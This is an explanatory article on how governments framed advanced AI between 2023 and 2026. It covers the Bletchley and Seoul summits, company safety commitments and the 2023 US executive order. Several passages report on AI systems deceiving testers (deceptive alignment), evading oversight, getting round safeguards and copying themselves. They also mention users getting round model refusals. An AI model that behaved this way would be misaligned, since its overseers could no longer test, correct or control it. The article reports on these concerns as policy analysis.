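# How governments framed advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

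## What it means for a government to frame AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that works out from its input how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. This is roughly the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The European Union, the United States and the United Nations all use it in their own rules or guidance. The definition covers both spam filters and chatbots that can write working software, so a government that wants an AI policy has to decide which part of AI to talk about.

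A government frames AI by choosing what to say AI is, which harm or benefit to treat as most important, who it thinks causes that harm or benefit, and who it thinks should act. The term comes from communication research, where the usual definition is Robert Entman's, from 1993. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes the passage in which he defines framing as selecting some aspects of a thing and making them stand out, so as to favour one account of the problem, its cause, its moral weight and its remedy. A frame can be accurate, and two ministers who agree on every fact of an incident may still frame it differently and want different laws.

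### One break-in, four policies

In an invented case, a man uses a commercial chatbot to break into a hospital's computer network. The chatbot finds a server with an old security flaw, writes code to exploit it and drafts the email that tricks a nurse into giving up her password. The hospital cancels operations for two days.

Under a frontier-risk framing, officials treat the most capable models (frontier AI) as a possible source of severe harm and ask why a publicly sold model could do this. Their policy is to test models for hacking ability before release. Officials who prefer an opportunity framing see AI mainly as a source of growth and better services, and slow adoption as the main danger. They notice that the hospital was running old software, and they pay for AI tools that find and repair such flaws. A security framing focuses on the attacker, who may be a criminal or work for a hostile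 state. The police and intelligence services pursue him, and the government tries to prevent criminals and hostile states from getting the best models. Under a product framing, the chatbot is a commercial service and the company that sold it is responsible for its output, so the hospital sues the company or a regulator fines it.

A government can do all of this at once, and most do some of each. But money and parliamentary time are limited, and they tend to go to whatever the government puts first. A reader can identify which framing an official text uses by asking five questions, answered here for the hospital case.

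| Question | Frontier risk | Opportunity | Security | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the government say AI is? | A model with possibly dangerous abilities | A tool for growth and better services | A weapon and a strategic asset | A service on the market |
| Which harm or benefit comes first? | Severe harm, from misuse or from the system itself | Better defences, and the cost of adopting them late | Attack by criminals or hostile states | Injury to users and the public |
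| Who or what causes it? | The model's capability | Old systems and slow buyers | The attacker | The provider |
| What does it regulate? | The model | Very little; it funds use and removes obstacles | Use of the model and access to it | The provider and the content |
| Which body acts? | A testing institute | An economic or health ministry | Police, intelligence services, armed forces | A regulator or a court |

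The fourth question deserves the most attention because the answer determines who has to change their behaviour. Rules on the model apply to the developer before anyone has used it. Rules on use place no duties on the developer and take effect only when someone does something forbidden. Rules on content cover outputs, such as fake videos, whatever system made them. Rules on the provider give a company duties, such as keeping records or answering complaints.

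### Two views of the technology

These framings rest on two views of what AI is. One is that AI is an ordinary technology, which people and firms direct as they direct electricity or the internet. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect large effects, but over decades, because organisations change slowly. Their best reason for treating AI this way in policy is that a model can lack the context needed to recognise misuse. An attacker who wants an employee's password looks through social media, chooses a target, asks a model for a persuasive email and then uses what the victim gives away. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. The plan that joins them is in the attacker's own code, so the model cannot distinguish phishing from marketing. A developer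 who tries to stop the harm inside the model will either obstruct honest users or miss the attacker. The main defences therefore belong outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training. This reasoning is strongest for emails and weaker for a request for code to break into a particular hospital's server, although the hospital's own security team might have good reason to ask for the same code.

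The other view is that an AI system may come to act on its own, against its operators' intentions and in ways they cannot readily correct. Its best-known statement is one sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence contains no argument, but the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that institutions have to exist before the danger does, and noted that pandemics were not on the public's mind before COVID-19. There would be no chance to learn from the first case of a harm that nobody survives. The worry is greater if a system can behave well under test and differently once it has power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, and regard it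 as an engineering problem. They also rely on organisations' habit of giving a system important work only after it has done minor work reliably. Much of the disagreement is about this safeguard, because it works only as long as good conduct in minor work predicts good conduct in important work, and with a deceptive system it does not.

A minister who protects against one danger can worsen the other, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede. Keeping powerful models in a few hands may help to contain a runaway system, but it concentrates power and leaves defenders with worse tools. Spreading models widely does the reverse. Their 2026 sequel for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, names hospitals among the places with weak defences and argues for spending on those defences first. Models that anyone can download trail the best ones by only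 months, so restrictions delay access only briefly. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for stronger justification the more a measure acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause them or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Compulsory testing of every model before release would do at least the first two.

However, these views of AI do not correspond neatly to the framings. The sequel responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about danger. He argues that AI has abilities that surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary regulation of what companies may sell. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that gradual effects do not prove that a technology is normal. Yet it allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because the West must not slow its own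 defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. This security framing rests on the opposite view of AI. A product framing does not require either view. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell notes that the normal-technology argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

### The instruments and their legal force

Governments describe AI to the public in documents that carry very different weight. Summit declarations, such as the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, are among the lightest. They create no obligations under international law, though the US State Department says in its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* that such a text "may carry significant moral or political weight". A 2024 report for the United Nations International Law Commission adds that non-binding agreements can still have some legal effects.

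A voluntary commitment is a promise that companies make to a government, usually in public and without a penalty for breaking it. Starting in July 2023, the White House collected eight such promises from AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke them down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies using their public documents. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. On protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public proof. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, so the score for weights is a weaker measure of their conduct than the other scores. It does show how little an outsider can check, since the White House set up no monitoring.

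An executive order is a US president's directive to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. A later president can generally revoke it. For example, the first President Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their workers that they had no legal duty to join a union. Clinton reversed that order in 1993, the second Bush reversed Clinton's in 2001, and Obama reversed the second Bush's in 2009 (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*). A statute is harder to undo because the legislature that passed it has to act again. The best-known AI statute is the EU's AI Act.

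Chinese ministries and agencies issue "measures" that, unlike pledges, bind companies, although no parliament has voted on them. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which China Daily published in English, requires the head of the department to sign such a rule and allows several departments to issue one jointly. Measures rank below laws and below the regulations of the State Council, the central government's cabinet. A department may not use them to add to the duties of citizens or firms without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order.

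Finally, technical standards specify how to do something, such as how to label a synthetic image. In China, only mandatory national standards are binding, according to SESEC's *Chinese Standardization*. Recommended national standards are voluntary, as are those set by sectors, localities, associations and companies, so a Chinese standard with an official-looking number may not be mandatory.

### Why wording alone is weak evidence

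Governments that use the same word may be regulating different things. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compared official AI texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. It measured how often terms occur within 15 words of each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means they always occur together. In the EU texts, "safety" was most strongly associated with "health" (0.52). In the American texts, it was most strongly associated with "robustness" (0.38), an engineering term for a system's ability to keep working under strain. The Chinese term *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was most strongly associated with "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments share a vocabulary but are not addressing the same thing. Some of the contrast may come from the types of document compared, which include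 a European statute, an American executive order and a Chinese diplomatic initiative.

An order also does not guarantee that agencies will act. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022) found public evidence of implementation for fewer than 40% of the requirements in two executive orders and one statute on AI, all of which had the force of law. It also found that 88% of the agencies examined had failed to provide the required plan on their powers to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) reported a great improvement. Only 12% of agencies had published their plans under the 2019 order, whereas 86% filed the documents required by a 2024 White House memorandum. The second figure covers only the largest agencies, which have the most staff for such work, so the real gain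 is probably smaller. Funding also lagged, with 65% of agencies making no specific request for AI funds in their 2025 budgets.

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, warns that national strategies often set out visions beyond what the state can carry out soon. It still takes their wording seriously, because public framing can determine what counts as a problem. This seems right, since official language is good evidence of what a government wants people to worry about or hope for. But it is a poor guide to what the government will enforce, which has to be judged from the legal instrument, the body in charge and the budget.

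### Policy language before the first summit

Until 2023 the main word in international AI policy was "trustworthy". The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is not binding, and its five principles cover shared growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that 42 countries, 36 of them OECD members, signed up in May 2019. In June the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation.

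The OECD wanted a stable policy environment that would foster both trust in AI and its adoption, so safety was partly a means to wider use. In the terms of the hospital case, this is an opportunity framing with a good deal of product framing in it: AI is useful, people will use it if it works properly, and those who build and run it should answer for it. The OECD initially said little about the possibility that a system might misbehave and that people would have to stop it. It revised the text only in May 2024, to say that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or shows undesired behaviour.

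OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people tried for themselves what such a model could do. The extinction statement followed on 30 May 2023. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. Meta's leaders did not sign. Warnings about runaway machines were old, but ministers could no longer dismiss them as outsiders' fears once the people building the systems had signed one.

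The Center for AI Safety also asked governments to deal with existing harms, such as misinformation. The comparison with nuclear war, however, was new in official circles, and it changed which harm AI policy put first and the cause it addressed. The statement did not say what to regulate or which body should do it, so governments had to work that out in the roughly five months before they met at Bletchley Park.

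## The Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, 2023 and 2024

Before the Bletchley Park summit opened on 1 November 2023, the British government had decided that a state body would test the most capable AI models and that ministers would not rush to legislate. At the summit, Britain, 27 other countries and the European Union signed a joint declaration on the dangers of these models, which left each of them free to choose its own policy.

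### How the UK arrived at its agenda

AI companies were using the word "frontier" before the summit adopted it. In July 2023 four of them launched an industry body and applied the word to models more capable than any that then existed. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, dismissed it as an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation. The British government still adopted the word, and in September it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The government was building this team to do its own evaluations of the most capable models.

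Officials did widen the definition. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, applied "frontier AI" to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Including models that "match" current ones covers some already on the market, which resolves half of Strait's objection. The other half stands because a model drops out of the definition once better ones appear, however many people still use it.

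The introduction also limited the summit to two dangers. One was misuse, such as using AI to plan a biological attack or break into a computer network. The other was loss of control, in which advanced systems do not follow human values and intentions.

The fullest official account of both is the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published in the last week of October 2023. It describes two ways people might lose control of AI. They might hand decisions to AI systems little by little, because the systems are cheaper or perform better, until taking the decisions back becomes too difficult. Alternatively, a system might act to reduce human control, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious person's instructions or from a goal that the developers never intended.

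Officials admitted in 2023 that the evidence for the second route was thin. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) often got stuck in loops. No system could copy itself and survive on the internet, though some could perform parts of the task. Officials called catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed". They were almost as cautious about biological weapons, because no study had established that a chatbot helped an attacker more than a web search did. Eight outside experts commented on the paper, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, and Arvind Narayanan, who later argued that AI is a normal technology. The government said the paper did not represent its policy or the experts' views.

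Even in this paper, officials described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny people its benefits, rather than as weapons or runaway systems. This was an argument about opportunity, and it made work on safety a condition of growth.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made the same connection at the Royal Society on 26 October. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he warned of chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and fraud, and then of humanity losing control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He quoted the extinction statement in full, but added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over". He argued for acting anyway because the harm would be very great if it came, and because the developers themselves were warning of it.

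Sunak concluded from this that the state needed its own testers, because companies should not mark their own homework and only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He announced an AI Safety Institute to do the testing. But he refused to "rush to regulate", arguing that Britain should encourage innovation and that nobody could write sensible laws for something not yet understood. His budget alone looked like a growth policy with a safety programme attached, since most of the money was for other things. Sunak put £100 million into the taskforce, which he called more than any other country spent on AI safety, but almost £1 billion into a supercomputer and a further £100 million into using AI to find treatments for incurable diseases. A supercomputer can serve safety research too, and the institute later received priority access to one.

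### The text of the Bletchley Declaration

The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Japan, Nigeria, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the larger EU members. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with the benefits of AI, then turns to risks in daily life, such as bias and threats to privacy. It does not discuss frontier AI until its fourth paragraph, where the governments repeat the British definition almost word for word and add narrow systems whose abilities could cause comparable harm.

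The governments then distinguished the danger of "potential intentional misuse" from that of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means that a system pursues what people meant it to pursue. The distinction matters for policy because police can look for someone who misuses a system, and a company can close that person's account, but neither remedy addresses a control problem that arises without a culprit. The governments attributed both dangers to abilities that are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

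In its best-known sentence, the Bletchley Declaration describes potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", stemming from the models' most significant capabilities. It does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". Even so, its concern that a model might be too capable was a large step from the OECD's 2019 principles, in which the typical concern was an untrustworthy system.

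The commitments are much weaker than the assessment of the risks. The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", which could differ with national circumstances and law. They said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans. They also endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Governments could sign this whether they were preparing a comprehensive AI law, like the EU, or planning none, like the UK.

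That latitude probably helps explain why China signed. Before the summit, Sunak had defended inviting China by arguing that a serious strategy had to include all the leading AI powers. In his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said that those who had opposed the invitation, and those who had thought agreement impossible, "were wrong". He was right that the countries could agree on wording, but China had accepted a description of the risk without accepting any outside check on its companies.

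### Objections in London and the organisers' answer

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, and its Adam Cantwell-Corn set out the letter's case in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). The signatories, who included Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO, complained that the summit dwelt on remote risks while algorithms were already being used to dismiss workers and profile borrowers by postcode. They also objected that the "communities and workers most affected by AI" had little part in the event, while the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for them.

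The first complaint also came from inside an allied government. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, raised it in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit. In her *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity. She then asked whether the threat was not also existential for a pensioner removed from his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

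This changes the meaning of the word. Wrongful imprisonment gravely harms a family, but a court can free the man and a government can ban the software. The argument for preparing early against extinction depends on there being no way to correct it afterwards. Harris's examples have the advantage of needing no forecast. She also left out loss of control. The threats to humanity she described all came from people using AI as a weapon, so her "full spectrum" was in this respect narrower than the British agenda.

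In the same speech, Harris also supported testing frontier models. She announced a US AI Safety Institute and said that an executive order signed earlier that week would require developers to report their safety tests to the government. She differed more sharply with Sunak over legislation. Harris called the companies' voluntary commitments a first step and asked Congress to pass laws, arguing that without strong oversight some technology companies put profit before the public.

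In its introduction to the summit, the UK government denied that it was playing down misinformation, discrimination or mass automation. It argued that international bodies, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, and countries' own domestic processes were already dealing with these issues, and that a new summit should not duplicate their work. It planned a small meeting of about 100 people to keep the discussion focused. Officials held four preliminary events with partners such as the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute, and ministers later told Parliament that they had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders.

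This division of labour was reasonable, since no international body had yet taken charge of frontier risk, while several were working on discrimination. But it depended on the other processes producing results, and Britain's domestic process was a white paper from a government whose leader had just promised not to rush to regulate. The answer to the second complaint was weaker still, because the letter had asked for an equal seat at the table and preliminary workshops offered only a chance to be heard.

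The discussions were broader than the agenda. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 representatives attended, and participants on both days wanted current harms tackled with the same energy as frontier risks, though they disagreed about which should come first.

### The AI Safety Institute and the testing agreement

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) on the Bletchley summit's second day. This made the Frontier AI Taskforce permanent, and Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* states that the institute's mission is to "prevent surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The institute was to test new models before and after release, starting with those expected in 2024,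 and to study risks ranging from bias to loss of control. It had agreed to partner with its new American counterpart and with Singapore. Japan and Canada welcomed the institute warmly, whereas the German government said that it was "interestedly taking notice".

The institute depended on the companies' consent for access to models. On the same afternoon, a group that Sunak called "like-minded governments" agreed with leading developers to test new models before release. In the more cautious wording of the chair's summary, the companies would support "appropriate" independent evaluation of their next models, and governments would develop testing capacity "depending on their circumstances". The participants did not settle what would happen if a model failed.

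Some participants at Bletchley Park proposed turning voluntary commitments into law and, in some circumstances, presuming a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. Capability thresholds would act as gates that a model had to pass before deployment. Participants also suggested that governments test models early in training, when a developer can still change course easily. The UK government recorded these as "more ambitious policies" and left them for the next summits, in South Korea and France.

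### Seoul: safety, innovation and inclusivity

South Korea and the UK hosted the second summit, partly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced two main government texts, both reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement on the second, but China signed neither.

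The leaders call safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" in the declaration. The governments at Bletchley had also praised AI's benefits, but their programme of work concerned frontier risk. At Seoul innovation and inclusivity became aims in their own right, and the ministers gave each a section of policies. For innovation, they planned to support the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance to "revolutionize productivity", and to help small firms, start-ups and universities get access to AI resources. For inclusivity, they promised education, more languages and a larger role for developing countries. The opportunity framing had therefore entered the summit texts nine months before the Paris summit of February 2025, and nearly all the governments that signed the Seoul texts had endorsed the warning at Bletchley.

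The Seoul summit's emphasis on inclusivity answered only part of the previous autumn's criticism. The open letter had been about workers and others whom AI was already harming, while the Seoul texts are mostly about sharing AI's benefits between and within countries. The ministers' section on safety does use Harris's wording, beginning with the need to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", from current models as well as frontier ones.

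The frontier-risk language became more exact at Seoul, even as the other aims grew. The ministers described two kinds of model that could pose "severe risks" without adequate safeguards. One could give meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. The other could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. This list gave evaluators specific behaviours to look for, where Bletchley had referred vaguely to "issues of control". The ministers wrote of a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight. Tests of knowledge or skill do not measure propensity, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

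The ministers also said they would work with companies and researchers to find the thresholds at which such risks become severe. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement among countries to develop shared thresholds. However, the ministers signed only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, so they were not obliged to produce any by then.

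#### The companies' commitments

The companies promised more than the governments did. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

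The central promise concerned thresholds for severe risks. Each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its models, at what level a severe risk would become "intolerable" if nothing reduced it, and what the company would do to stay below that level. If its safeguards could not keep a model below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy that model. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, adds that the companies were to release details of their thresholds before the summit in France.

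The Seoul commitments resemble the "gates" that participants had discussed at Bletchley, but with the important difference that each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its own model has passed. A developer under commercial pressure can set a threshold high or judge its safeguards sufficient. The main check is publication, which lets outsiders compare frameworks and ask why one company tolerates what another does not. The White House's voluntary commitments of 2023 had also relied on publicity, and companies' public records of keeping them were very uneven. Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments as an important step, but added in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

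#### A network of institutes

The leaders attached a statement of intent on AI safety science to their declaration. In it they expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", through which safety institutes could share information about models, build evaluations together and monitor incidents. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported this as an agreement to launch the network. Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reported that South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, used the summit to promote a Korean safety institute that would join the network.

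The network of institutes was less ambitious than a treaty or an international inspectorate, and easier to carry out because institutes could begin exchanging methods without new laws. Common methods are also useful because a developer that faces a different test in every country has good reason to resist all of them. But under the founding text, members will share information only "as appropriate", and the network has no authority over a company or a member state.

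### The International AI Safety Report

The most lasting result of the Bletchley summit has been a scientific report. In his October speech, Sunak had proposed an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. The countries at the summit agreed, and the British science ministry commissioned Bengio to lead a "State of the Science" report. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit, where ministers resolved to support further editions.

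The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025. Its main finding was that the future of general-purpose AI is "remarkably uncertain". Some of the experts thought the worst risks were decades away, while others expected severe dangers to public safety within a few years. They did agree that researchers could not explain in humanly understandable terms how these systems reach their outputs. The report gave ministers little guidance on what to do, but it recorded the disagreement among scientists in a form that neither side could easily dismiss as the other's propaganda.

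The second and latest edition followed on 3 February 2026, shortly before the summit in India. More than 100 experts worked on it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the writers kept full discretion over the content. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report notes that the secretariat sits in UK AISI, so the UK still provides much of the staff and attention needed to organise the report. The report contains no specific policy recommendations.

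The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in ineffective rules, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Sunak had used the risk of acting too early to justify putting off legislation in 2023. The risk of waiting is a reason not to put it off indefinitely. So is the report's finding, highlighted in CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, that tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves in real use. Pre-release testing was the main practical measure agreed at Bletchley. The report also found that many companies had published voluntary safety frameworks, as promised at Seoul, but that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn risk management into formal requirements.

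The report now has a counterpart at the United Nations. A UN scientific panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, released its preliminary findings on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the panel's seven fields, which include human rights, the economy, child safety and the environment as well as security. This range is much closer to what the critics of 2023 had wanted. The warning about extreme risk has not softened with the broader scope. Bengio cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and said that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, either by themselves or through malicious users. Less than three years earlier, British officials had treated the possibility of AI systems causing such harm by themselves as hypothetical.

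### The five questions

Both summits mainly used the frontier-risk framing, but they departed from its usual form on the fourth question. Governments that see the model as the source of danger would normally regulate it. At Bletchley and Seoul, they instead agreed to study and test models, and left developers to make the only specific promise to withhold dangerous ones.

| Question | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
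|---|---|---|
| What do governments say AI is? | A source of great benefits whose most capable models nobody fully understands | The same, and an industry to build up |
| Which harm or benefit comes first? | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Safety, innovation and inclusivity together; the ministers single out severe risks |
| Who or what causes the harm? | The model's capabilities, with or without a malicious user | The same, and a model's tendency to evade oversight |
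| What do they regulate? | Nothing new | Nothing new; companies set limits for their own models |
| Which body acts? | National safety institutes, with a scientific panel to inform them | A planned network of institutes, and the companies |

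## The United States executive order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. The British government had confined the summit's agenda to frontier risk, but Biden's order covered almost every concern about AI. It runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register.

In the opening section of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden says AI holds "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". He names the dangers as fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security. He does not mention loss of control there, but it appears a few pages later in a definition.

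### Eight principles and their legal force

Biden set out eight principles in Section 2 and turned them into instructions to federal agencies in Sections 4 to 11.

| Section | Main framing | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Frontier risk and security | Make developers of the largest models report to the government |
| 5 | Opportunity and competition | Ease visas for AI specialists; help small firms; watch for abuse by dominant ones |
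| 6 | Worker protection | Study the effects on jobs and write good practice for employers |
| 7 | Civil rights | Prevent discrimination in criminal justice, public benefits, housing and hiring |
| 8 | Consumer protection | Apply existing law to AI in health care, transport and education |
| 9 | Privacy | Review the government's use of purchased personal data |
| 10 | Government use | Appoint chief AI officers and set minimum safeguards for risky uses |
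| 11 | Leadership abroad | Work with allies on common rules and standards |

The order's sections differ greatly in legal force. Congress had passed no new law on workers, civil rights or consumers for Biden to rely on, so he mostly told departments to write guidance or use their existing powers, and he could only encourage independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws, classifies the order as applying primarily to government. The main exception is Section 4, where Biden used an existing statute to place duties on AI developers, which gave frontier risk the strongest legal backing of the order's many concerns.

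Section 4 also contains measures that have little to do with frontier models. Biden asked for methods of labelling synthetic images and video. He told the defence and homeland security departments to try using AI to find and repair flaws in government software. He also ordered a screening framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA, to guard against biological weapons. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require their grant holders to buy only from suppliers that followed it. The screening would hinder attackers whichever AI model they used, and even if they used none.

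### The definition of a dangerous model

The order's frontier rules apply to any "dual-use foundation model". Such a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels). It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and be useful in many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

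The definition gives three examples of such tasks. The first is making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. The third is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". "Permitting" could mean that the model does the evading or that it helps a person to do it. If the model does the evading, an American legal text included loss of control seven months before the ministers at Seoul described models that could evade oversight.

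A model can meet the order's definition even if it has safeguards. A chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents still qualifies if it has the underlying ability, since users may find a way round the refusal. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because a user can retrain them to remove the refusals. Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of such models, but he did not restrict them.

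### What companies had to report, and under what law

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to collect information from companies. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from them, to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

Developers had to describe any current or planned training of such a model and how they protected the process from sophisticated attackers. They had to say who owned and held the model's weights and how they protected them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, and explain how they had responded. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these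 tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software exploits, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

Companies did not need permission to train or release a model, and in the interim a developer that had run no tests had no results to report. The government would learn about upcoming models, but the order gave it no new power to stop one that performed badly.

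The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations for American cloud companies under emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks. The companies would have to report any foreign customer who rented their computers to train a large model that might help in such attacks.

### The thresholds, with a worked example

A developer cannot know before training whether a model will be good at designing weapons. Biden therefore told the Commerce Department to define technical conditions for reporting. He also set interim conditions based on computing power. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

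By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens operations, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, a parameter takes part in roughly two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model processes the token, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count.

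| Invented model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Must report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model A | 500 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Language model B | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Biological model | 7 billion | 3 trillion | 1.26 × 10^23 | Yes |

Models A and B have the same design, and model A would have crossed the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens. Crossing the threshold does not itself change a model's abilities. The biological model has too few parameters to be a dual-use foundation model, which needs tens of billions, but it would still come under the interim threshold because that covered "any model" trained with enough computing power.

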